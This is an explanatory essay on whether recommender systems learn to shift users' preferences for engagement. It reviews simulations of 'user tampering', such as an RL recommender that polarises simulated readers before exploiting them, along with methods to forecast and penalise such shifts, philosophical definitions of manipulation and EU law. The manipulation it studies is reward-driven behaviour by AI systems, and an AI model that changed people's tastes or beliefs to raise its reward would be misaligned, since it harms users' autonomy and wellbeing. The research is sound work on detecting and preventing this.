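*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that whether a system has an incentive to change its users depends on the training method. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would raise the score but the learner acts as if it wouldn't. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round and one that always defects averages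 −0.5. The researchers set γ, the weight given to future rewards, to zero, so the agents were supposed to ignore the future and defect, and with ordinary training they did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many of these agents cooperated. Each copy's training rule still gave no weight to the future, but the copies with the best scores were often those whose earlier cooperation was now raising their scores, so the selection kept them.

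In a toy news recommender, the same method made simulated readers' interests change faster and further. It also changed the mix of readers faster, since readers who disliked the recommendations used the service less. The researchers had built both effects into the simulation, so the result shows that the training method can amplify such changes, not that they happen among real readers. The researchers also tried moving the learners between environments, so that no learner could benefit later from reward it had given up earlier. This largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

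Companies also select among systems by testing several versions and keeping the one with the best results. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues first tried penalising images that people opened and left within a second. Home-feed results improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less often, so the engineers shortened the limit for those users to half a second. That correction was sensible, but selecting versions by a month of results could also favour ones that happen to change users profitably, even if no model optimises for anything beyond the current session.

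### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, named the problem "user tampering" and gave a test for it. A system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect people's later preferences.

They also built a simulation in which a system recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side raise the chance that users click on their own side's articles, to a maximum of 75%.

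After training with a standard reinforcement learning method, the system showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session to test what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made them more partisan. In the second half it mostly showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, and showed them mainly centrist articles.

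A much cruder system, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to tampering even though other strategies did about as well. But the similar rewards could also mean that the incentive to tamper was weak, even in a world designed to reward it. The comparison is also imperfect because about a third of the crude system's ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so it polarised users a little by accident.

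The simulation depends on the rule that opposing articles polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research on social media, but in the 2020 trial, Facebook users who saw more from opposing sources did not become measurably more polarised.

### Predicting changes before a system goes live

Carroll, Russell and colleagues asked how a company could detect and prevent unwanted changes in users before it deploys a new recommender. They tested their method only on simulated users.

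**The model of changing preferences.** The model represents a person's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a similar list, x. Combining the two lists, as in matrix factorisation, gives the value the person gets from engaging with the item. At each step the system offers a selection of items, and the person is more likely to choose those with higher values. The selection also affects the person's preferences at the next step. The simulated people tend to adopt "convenient" preferences, which they expect the system to satisfy, while still giving some weight to their current preferences.

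**Predicting the effect of a new system.** A company can't observe people's preferences, but it has records of what it offered them and what they chose. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 of these records, each ten steps long. The network estimates a person's preferences at the next step, and training adjusts it until those estimates explain the choice the person made.

To test a new system, the researchers give the network a person's history and let the new system make an offer. The network predicts what the person would choose, the researchers add that choice to the history, and the process repeats. This forecasts how the person's preferences would change before anyone has used the new system. The forecasts were almost as accurate as those of a method that was given the true rules of the simulation. They require the company to know how preferences lead to choices,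 and real forecasts would be more reliable if the records came from many different past systems.

**Safe shifts.** The researchers don't try to define a good change. They choose some changes that they trust, call them "safe shifts", and measure how far a system departs from them:

D = the sum over all steps of the average of (x · u − x · s)

Here x is the item the person chose, u is their preferences under the system being tested, and s is the preferences they would have had at that step under the safe shift. The dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the results.

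In their slides, Carroll and colleagues illustrate preferences with a scale from dry journalism to sensationalised news. Suppose a reader starts with preferences of 0.8 for dry journalism and 0.2 for sensational news, and a month with a new system changes them to 0.3 and 0.9. She then picks a purely sensational story. It is worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth 0.2 before, so it adds 0.7 to D if her starting preferences are the standard. A high D means people are engaging with things their "safe" selves would not have valued.

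Carroll and colleagues use two standards. The first is people's starting preferences, and the second is the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, which the researchers call "natural preference shifts". But the first standard penalises even changes like discovering opera, and the second relies on a random feed, which isn't the same as life without a recommender. The researchers accept that their measure will flag some harmless changes.

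The study compared short-sighted systems with far-sighted ones that used reinforcement learning. It also included a version of each trained to satisfy people's current, starting and "natural" preferences equally.

| System | Value by users' current preferences | Value by their starting preferences | Value by their "natural" preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
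| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with safe shifts | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with safe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary far-sighted system got the most engagement but also changed people the most. They came to choose things they would have placed no value on at the start. Measured against starting preferences, D is 7.57 (7.49 + 0.08) for this system and 3.72 for the short-sighted one, so the short-sighted system also changed people considerably.

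Adding safe shifts to the far-sighted system's goal almost eliminated the departure, but reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but few companies would willingly accept it. The system's high total is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the system to maximise that total.

In practice, a company would have to train and evaluate the system using predicted users. A far-sighted system trained this way with safe shifts scored 15.52 with the "true" simulated users, close to the original 16.05. The forecasts also correctly ranked this system above one trained without safe shifts, but the predicted total for the system without safe shifts was 7.17, while its true total was 3.36. A company using these forecasts would have identified the worse system but underestimated how bad it was.

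Carroll and colleagues used only simulated people, and deliberately made their choices more consistent in some regions of preference space so that a system would gain by moving them there. The results show what a far-sighted system can do if people respond in this way, and that the method can detect it, but they don't show that real people do respond in this way.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a related safeguard that limits how much a person's preferences change, both in total and at any one step, relative to a baseline system. It notes that the right baseline depends on the person's culture and development.

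### Attempts to measure manipulation

Other researchers have tried to measure manipulation with data from real users. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, developed a benchmark in which simulated users first rate each item on its own, and the highest-rated items are treated as their favourites. The researchers then record how often the users click and what share of those clicks goes to favourites. If clicks rise while that share falls, they count this as manipulation.

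In one simulation, a strategy that planned ahead got clicks on 38.6% of its recommendations, compared with 36.3% for one that followed people's initial tastes. Only 28% of the planner's clicks were on people's favourites, compared with 67% for the other strategy. The planner got fewer clicks in the first nine rounds and more from the tenth on. Ordinary click predictors could also learn the strategy from the planner's records. When half of one predictor's training records came from the planner, only 32% of its clicks were on favourites.

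Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users fitted to real logs from NetEase, a games company. A system trained to maximise clicks raised the click rate from 44% to 55%, and the favourites' share fell from almost 100% to 57%. They conclude that real users can be manipulated, but the system interacted only with a model of those users, which may respond unrealistically to recommendations unlike any in the logs. The measure also counts a welcome discovery as a sign of manipulation if the person hadn't rated it highly beforehand.

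*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) uses Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to estimate how much effort people must make to show a recommender that their tastes have changed. For each category, such as thrillers, its Barrier-to-Exit measure adds up the ratings a person gives between a period of unusually high interest and a period of unusually low interest. A higher total suggests that leaving the category took more effort.

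Among about 50,000 people whose tastes had changed by this definition, the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over 20 years. But the study had no comparison group without recommendations, so it can't show that Amazon's algorithm caused the rise. Ratings are also only a small part of the data Amazon uses, the early years had few observations, and the reviewers sampled were unusually active. Rystrøm says he found no "smoking gun". He also notes that in the 2014 MovieLens study, variety declined less for people who followed recommendations than for those who didn't, which shows that a trend can be misleading without a comparison group.

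### What would show the effect

Sceptics reply to Russell that nobody has demonstrated the effect he describes in a deployed system, and Carroll and colleagues agree that its extent in practice is still unmeasured. One commenter on zdgroff's post prefers a simpler explanation: people click on extreme posts, the algorithm shows them more of these posts, and they become more extreme. This explanation fits the same observations and requires only a system that optimises for immediate clicks, so it is the better default until someone finds evidence of the incentive.

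The lack of evidence does not show that there is no effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that nearly all popular recommenders are proprietary and that outside researchers can rarely get access to them. Outsiders can reorder a feed with a browser extension, but they can't retrain the company's algorithm to optimize over a different time horizon.

To test whether rewarding long-term engagement leads a recommender to change its users' tastes, a company could randomly assign users to two recommenders that differ only in whether their training rewards engagement weeks later. After six months, it could show everyone the same random selection of items for a week. If tastes had moved further towards topics that produce a lot of engagement in the group whose recommender was trained on later engagement, that reward would be the cause. zdgroff proposes a simpler version,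 which compares people who have used a recommender with people who haven't and checks whether the first group has become more predictable.

Such a result would show that the system changed people, but not that it made those recommendations because changing people increased its reward. To test that, the company could train a third recommender whose long-term reward for each user was based on similar users who had not seen its recommendations, so that changing a user would not increase its reward. If this recommender did not recommend the items that had shifted people's tastes, that would be good evidence of the incentive. The experiment would be close to the test that Kasirzadeh and Evans define.

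The company would also have to rule out that the system had merely given people information. Suppose the far-sighted system spends a month showing people clips from a channel they rarely click on at first, and they later watch it often. The company could tell another random group about the channel once and give them a short sample. If that group ended up watching the channel just as much, the month of clips would have had no more effect than the brief introduction.

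## What makes an influence manipulative

If a company ran such experiments and found that its recommender had changed what people like because doing so raised engagement, it could still deny that it had manipulated anyone. Teachers, friends and novelists also change what people like, sometimes on purpose. Calling an influence manipulative is a claim about how it worked on the person, and philosophers disagree about what makes that claim true.

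### Persuasion, coercion and nudges

Suppose a subscriber is about to cancel a streaming service. The company could send her a list of new films that match her tastes. This is rational persuasion, because it gives her reasons she can weigh. Threatening to publish her viewing history would be coercion, which *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes as leaving someone only one acceptable choice. A coerced person can still think clearly, and gives in because she sees that the alternatives are worse. The company could also fill the cancellation page with her children's profile pictures and the words "They'll miss you". It would be making no real argument and no threat, and many people would call this manipulative.

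A nudge is a subtle influence meant to help people choose better without forcing them, such as placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Some nudges only supply information, while others rely on quirks of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, gives the example of patients who are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate".

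Every order of posts in a feed influences readers, but that doesn't excuse any particular order. Defenders of nudges point out that a surgeon has to present the figure one way or the other, and companies could likewise argue that some post has to come first. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the doors just before they close.

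Some influences fit none of these categories. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking affect people's feelings even when they add no information, yet they aren't obviously manipulative. Manipulation therefore can't be defined as every influence between persuasion and coercion.

The word "manipulation" also covers changes to a person's situation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells a case in which a man wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic that has refused him. He climbs a water tower, and the police, believing he is suicidal, ask the clinic to admit him, which leaves it no choice. He influences the police by changing what they believe, but the clinic only by changing its options. A recommender can influence users in both ways, by changing what they think of a film or by not showing it to them.

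### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influence that is hidden, in that people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. A fuller version of the definition adds that the influence is intentional and works by "targeting and exploiting" weaknesses in how people decide. A customer can allow for a salesman's flattery if she recognizes it, but otherwise it shapes her decision without her having a say. Susser and colleagues consider this loss of autonomy a deeper harm than any money she loses. Researchers still use similar definitions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them.

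The main objection is that some manipulation is open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case about two colleagues who want the same promotion. One is a recovering alcoholic, and the other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his aim. She relapses, and he gets the job. Klenk adds the case of a moderate Republican who becomes more resentful of the left after using Twitter, even though she knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her emotionally and believes that the algorithm favours such posts.

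Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that neither woman was manipulated. They say that the alcoholic's colleague coerced her if she couldn't resist, and that if she could, she acted on bad reasons but made her own decision. This reply isn't convincing, because the colleague took away none of her options and so didn't coerce her in the usual sense. And if she acted on bad reasons, he had supplied them because he knew her weakness.

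Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the victim. If the influence has to stay hidden, a car salesman who plays on buyers' pride manipulates a customer who misses the trick but not one who spots it, even though he did the same thing to both. The account would also imply that a platform could end manipulation by educating its users, without changing its design. A defender could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough to make it manipulative. This reply answers the salesman example but not the example of the colleague, who hid nothing.

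A further problem in applying the account to recommenders is that users may know some things about the system and not others. Many people know that software orders their feed, but few know what it optimises for or what it has inferred about them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* expresses doubt that any general rule can settle which kind of ignorance matters. For example, X has published its ranking weights, so in one sense they are not hidden, yet hardly any user could explain why a particular post appeared.

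### Bypassed or corrupted reasoning

Another common view is that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, says these capacities include the abilities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options by one's own values and act on one's own judgement.

Manipulators often rely on their target's ability to reason. Gorin describes a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The trick works only if the voters infer that he is like them, so it doesn't bypass their reasoning. Other manipulators do subvert their target's reasoning. In one case, two friends are on their way to a play that one of them never wanted to see. That friend triggers the other's compulsion to check the stove, and they turn back, although the other had decided to see the play and still had good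 reason to.

Gorin's strongest counterexample involves no such interference. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James has manipulated him using only arguments, and Jacques reasoned well from what he already believed.

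One reply is that good reasoning must also reflect the reasons a person really has. If Jacques had no good reason to die, then his reasoning was faulty, and James exploited the fault. But this makes the account harder to apply, because someone has to say what a person's real reasons are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or self-interested, and that the account remains hard to assess until its defenders say which kind they mean.

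Recommenders can manipulate people even with accurate content. As *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real crashes. Similarly, a feed could frighten a woman out of walking home at night with true reports of assaults from all over the country, which fact-checking would not flag.

### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

In 1996 Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. A feed can most easily make people fall short of the ideal for attention.

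In this account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential, the ideals are what the manipulator thinks the norms are. A man who sincerely warns his neighbour that a harmless vaccine is dangerous is wrong, but he isn't manipulating her, because he is trying to give her a true belief. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which only the real quality of the belief matters.

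Nagging is a problem for both versions of the trickery view. A child who asks for ice cream 20 times doesn't trick anyone, and the parent who gives in may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. Others say that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common.

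Noggle's 2025 answer is that trickery and pressure both cause mistakes. Trickery gives people a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure makes them act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. For example, a parent who gives in to nagging still thinks the child shouldn't have ice cream but buys it anyway.

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure always works this way. A tired parent may sensibly decide that ten minutes of quiet is worth an ice cream. Noggle could say that such a parent has made a bargain, but then whether the child manipulated the parent depends on how tired the parent was. Cohen thinks that manipulation can't be defined exactly, and that cases are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest examples. The dispute continues. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*,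 De Marco and Davies announced an issue of articles by Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with responses from four other philosophers to follow in March 2027.

### Careless influence

Klenk looks at what the manipulator cares about. On his definition, someone acts manipulatively if and only if two things are true:

1. They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

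On Klenk's test, an influence is manipulative if the person would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. They can be open or secretive, and their claims can be true or false. The test works well in the case of James, who would presumably have used bad arguments if they had worked better. It also covers the colleague with the drinks.

Klenk applies the test to the meditation app Headspace, which sends people reminders. The reminders are manipulative if the designers chose them to increase engagement no matter what, but not if the designers chose them to show users that they have reason to meditate.

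Critics object that Klenk's definition covers far too much. Most shopkeepers play music, arrange their shelves and price things at £9.99 to sell goods, and they rarely care whether this shows customers a reason to buy. Klenk accepts that much of commerce is manipulative in his sense, but says that manipulation isn't always wrong. His reply is consistent, but people who accuse a platform of manipulation mean that it has wronged its users, and on his definition they would need a further argument to show that.

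### Five recommendations under four accounts

Five cases show how much the choice of definition affects which influences count as manipulative. Suppose that an employee picks every item by hand, so that the problem of machine intentions can wait until later.

- **Jazz album.** A music app recommends an album to a woman who plays a lot of quiet piano music, and tells her why. She loves it.
- **Autoplay.** A viewer has decided to watch one episode. The next one starts after a visible five-second countdown, because the company wants more viewing.
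- **Gambling.** A man is trying to give up betting but lingers on poker clips late at night. The app sends him more of them at that hour and doesn't tell him why.
- **Provocation.** A woman replies angrily to posts she hates. The platform wants replies, so it shows her more such posts without telling her the reason.
- **Secret re-ordering.** A platform moves hostile political posts down everyone's feed to reduce hostility between parties, and tells nobody.

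| Case | Hidden influence | Corrupted reasoning | Mistakes | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz album | No | No | No | Depends on the motive |
| Autoplay | No | Yes, if it defeats her plan | Yes, if it defeats her plan | Yes |
| Gambling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provocation | Yes | Depends on what the anger does | Depends on whether the anger is fair | Yes |
| Secret re-ordering | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on the motive |

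Only the gambling case is manipulation on all four accounts. The app exploits a weakness, the man doesn't know this, and he acts against his own judgement. The employee doesn't care whether there is any reason to watch the clips. The man also has a desire he wishes he didn't have, and Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders frustrate people's wishes about their own desires by relying on uninformative signals such as clicks. If the app told him why the clips appeared, the case would no longer be manipulation on the hidden-influence account, but it still would be on the other three.

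Recommending the jazz album seems innocent, and under three of the accounts it is. Under the fourth, it depends on why the employee chose the album. If he chose it because it suits her taste, and would not have chosen it otherwise, he was not careless. If he would have recommended anything that raised listening time, he acted manipulatively, even though she got the same album. This is a serious weakness in the fourth account if the purpose is to decide whether users have a complaint, because she has none.

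Autoplay and the secret re-ordering come out in opposite ways. The hidden-influence account clears autoplay, because the countdown is in plain view, and condemns the re-ordering, because nobody knows about it. The mistakes account tends to do the reverse. Autoplay gets a viewer to break her own plan, while the re-ordering may give people a fairer view of their opponents. (A viewer who had planned to watch all night makes no mistake, so the same button would manipulate one person and not another.)

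The provocation case depends on details that a company's logs don't contain. If the posts are typical of what the other side thinks, the woman's anger may be fair. If the platform has shown her the few worst examples among thousands, she will come to believe something false about millions of people. Either way, her anger might stop her from thinking clearly or prompt her to write a careful answer.

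The secret re-ordering also has a real precedent. Sunstein's *Manipulation* recounts that in 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, so that some saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Facebook was testing whether this would change the emotions users expressed, and it did. The later trials that slightly reduced hostility, including the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, used volunteers who had installed the software themselves. A platform that made the same change in secret would not have its users' consent.

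Even so, it is uncertain whether the secret re-ordering is manipulative. The longer definition of hidden influence requires the platform to exploit a vulnerability, and removing insults may not do that. The re-ordering could still be manipulation on the mistakes account if the other party really is hostile and the feed hides this from people who need to know. Good results don't settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to return. A friend may be right to manipulate her into staying away, but it would still have been better to find another way. A platform could easily announce the change and let people turn it off instead.

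### Systems without intentions

In practice, software rather than an employee chooses the clips. It predicts watch time partly from this man's habit of watching poker at midnight, and perhaps nobody at the company knows he exists. If manipulation requires an intention, it is unclear who could have had one.

Human manipulators don't always have a clear intention either. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how you get them to do it is enough for manipulation. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty. She doesn't consciously intend this, but it seems fair to call the presents manipulative.

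The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions on whether algorithms can manipulate people. One is that software can't manipulate because manipulation requires a state of mind, while another is that no state of mind is required. A third is that software manipulates only in a looser sense, and a fourth is that the manipulation comes from designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses instead on the person affected, and argues that someone is manipulated when an injustice explains their behaviour. Technology can contribute to an injustice whether or not it has intentions.

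*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* breaks the problem into four parts that researchers can examine separately. The table applies them to the gambling case, with software now choosing the clips.

| Part | Meaning | In the gambling case |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training | Present, because the clips increase watch time |
| Intent | One can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective | Depends on what the system predicts |
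| Covertness | How far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change them | High, if he doesn't know why the clips appear |
| Harm | The person is worse off than if the system had not acted | Likely, if he goes back to betting |

"Intent" here describes how the software works and doesn't imply consciousness. One test for intent that the paper cites, by Henry Ashton, requires that the system had other actions available, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it.

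An ordinary ranking model meets the test for some outcomes but not others. The model could have shown the man other clips, it predicted that he would watch this one, it records whether he did, and watching raises its score. By this test, it intended him to watch the clip. It didn't intend him to start betting again, because it neither predicts nor records that. A system trained on engagement measured weeks later might come closer to intending the relapse if it learned that people who relapse watch more gambling videos and it chose clips accordingly.

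The company's intentions are a separate question from the system's. If an engineer writes a rule that sends betting clips at midnight to anyone who has searched for help with gambling, the engineer is manipulating people, even though the software plans nothing. But a system might also learn to do this by itself when its engineers want only to show people videos they like. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* says that designers are still responsible for the safety of their systems in such cases. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could attribute intention to a system based on its designers' aims or the product's purpose or foreseeable effects, much as they do with negligence.

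None of the four parts makes a good definition alone. A system may have an incentive that it never learns to act on, and a system with random settings could do something manipulative by accident. A definition without intent would count such accidents as manipulation, but there is no agreed way to measure intent. Judging harm requires a baseline for comparison and depends on values. If a feed moves someone's politics to the left, researchers can measure the shift without being able to say whether it harmed that person.

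Treating every intentional influence as manipulation would make useful software count as manipulative, although it would avoid the argument about harm. To teach pupils anything, a program that chooses maths exercises has to influence what they believe. People can also ask to be influenced, for instance by telling a recommender to get them interested in maths.

For recommenders, the most useful of these ideas is the company's carelessness. Investigators can find out whether the company looked for harmful patterns, how it responded to any it found, and whether it would have kept a feature that raised engagement for bad reasons. They don't need to find a plan in the software or an engineer's admission of intent. The idea works less well for the software itself. Klenk suspects that machines can't aim to reveal reasons, since most don't even grasp causes. If that made all their influence careless,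 recommending the jazz album would be as manipulative as recommending the poker clips.

### The line in European Union law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers recommenders in principle, because its definition of an AI system includes software that infers how to generate recommendations. Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique substantially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

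A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques covers systems that learn such techniques in training without anyone intending it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, proposed interpreting "purposefully" in terms of the system's own planning. The final text bans techniques that have the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and under its preamble a company need not have intended the harm.

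*Strengthening the EU AI Act* also warned against tying manipulation too closely to secrecy, because guilt trips are manipulative but not hidden. The Act's preamble likewise includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, so the law is broader on this point than the hidden-influence account.

The harm threshold keeps most ordinary recommendations outside the ban. The preamble mentions important effects on physical or psychological health or finances, and says that common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves manipulative. It also counts harm that builds up over time, which could matter for feeds. *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that an evening of unwanted scrolling may only keep someone from doing the laundry, while years of it are a serious loss. To use that argument against a platform, a regulator would have to show that the system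 impaired users' decisions and that this caused the lost years.

The Digital Services Act has no such threshold. Its Article 25 forbids online platforms to design or run interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. Its examples include giving one option more prominence, asking again after a user has chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. The article does not apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it judged the site's paid blue checkmarks deceptive.

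Article 25 applies most naturally to buttons and menus, and it is less clear whether it covers the order of posts. Other parts of the Act deal directly with recommenders, requiring platforms to explain their main parameters in the terms and conditions and the largest platforms to reduce the risks that their required assessments identify. The Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design shows that it is willing to use the Act against features that keep people watching.

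Of the five cases, gambling is the most likely to fall under the AI Act's bans, because the losses can be ruinous. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would apply most clearly if the man were in debt, since a gambling problem isn't on its list of vulnerabilities unless it counts as a disability. Autoplay fits better under the Digital Services Act's rules on design or risk. The provocation case probably wouldn't meet the AI Act's threshold for harm unless a regulator could show serious psychological effects, and recommending the jazz album breaks no rule. The secret re-ordering would almost certainly fall outside the AI Act's ban because it doesn't do anyone enough harm, but a platform that left it out of its terms and conditions could still breach the duty to explain how its recommender works.

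## Whose preferences decide whether a change was good

Finding out whether a platform manipulated someone doesn't settle whether the change was good for them. Suppose YouTube recommends a bouldering video to a woman who has never climbed, and a year later she climbs twice a week. Her brother gets a video claiming that NASA faked the moon landings, and a year later he spends every evening on a forum for people who agree. Both approve of how they have changed, but most people would call her change good and his bad.

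### Being glad afterwards

People often decide what to do by predicting how they will feel later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of working on a paper instead of going to a film because she will be glad the next day that she did. This reasoning goes wrong if the later feeling is based on a mistake. Harman imagines an expedition on which misleading evidence would convince her that she had made an important discovery. She could predict that she would be glad she went, but that would be no reason to go. The brother is in much the same position, because he is glad to have learned something that isn't true.

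Harman argues that the reasoning can also fail when the later feeling is reasonable. A 14-year-old who has a baby will love the child and reasonably be glad it exists, but that doesn't mean she should get pregnant at 14. If she waits, she will probably be just as glad of a child she has in her twenties, so the same reasoning would support both choices. Her later gladness comes from love for a particular child, which she doesn't have when she decides. Similarly, the brother might be glad of his year on the forum because he met his best friend there. He has good reason to value the friendship, but that doesn't show the recommendation was good for him, since he might otherwise have made a friend at a choir.

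Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. Their friends and relatives have all become vampires and say it is wonderful, but they are judging it with a vampire's preferences. Lawyers and policymakers face the same difficulty when they judge an intervention by whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that this standard gives no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

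Judging a change by people's earlier preferences has the opposite problem. Before she saw the video, the woman would have called climbing two evenings a week a waste of time.

### Bob's preferences before, during and after

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this problem into mathematical form. In its model, a person has a separate reward function for each state of mind. A reward function gives each of the system's possible actions a number, which is higher the more the person likes the action. In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He believes the theories at the next step if the system shows them to him, and returns to his original views if it leaves him alone.

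| | System shows conspiracy theories | System leaves Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system makes five choices, and Bob starts with his original views.

| Preferences used for scoring | Theories at all five steps | Left alone at all five steps | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial ones | 5 × −100 = −500 | 5 × 10 = 50 | Left alone |
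| Those he has at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 5 × 10 = 50 | Theories |
| His final ones | 5 × 100 = 500 | 5 × 10 = 50 | Theories |

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time counts each click when Bob makes it, so it comes closest to scoring each moment by the preferences he has then. Under that scoring, turning Bob into a believer raises the total score in any run of at least three steps.

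Scoring by initial preferences protects Bob only because he starts out disliking the theories. If he had started as a believer, the same rule would lead the system to keep showing him the theories and to win him back if he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

Scoring by each moment also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob. If the original Bob had rated seeing the theories at −400 instead of −100, the first run would total 0 and leaving him alone would score higher. But over ten steps, showing him the theories would again score higher, by 500 points to 100. The believing Bob could exaggerate too, so the scores can't settle the dispute unless someone knows how to compare them.

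### Identical numbers, opposite judgements

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, even when she is tired. Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would approve of a nudge for Diana, but any rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases the same way.

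The researchers compared eight rules for what a system should maximise. The table shows what a system following each rule would do with Bob if he starts with his original views, and with Diana if she starts tired.

| Rule | Preferences that count | Result for Bob and Diana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each step | Influence them | Rewards the system for changing people |
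| Final | Those the person ends up with | Influence them | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Leave them alone | Can lock people into their first preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | Leave them alone | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Leave them alone | May rule out most useful actions |
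| Short-sighted | Present ones, one step at a time | Leave them alone | Can favour clickbait, because users lose trust only later |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Requires the designer to decide who is right |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leave them alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

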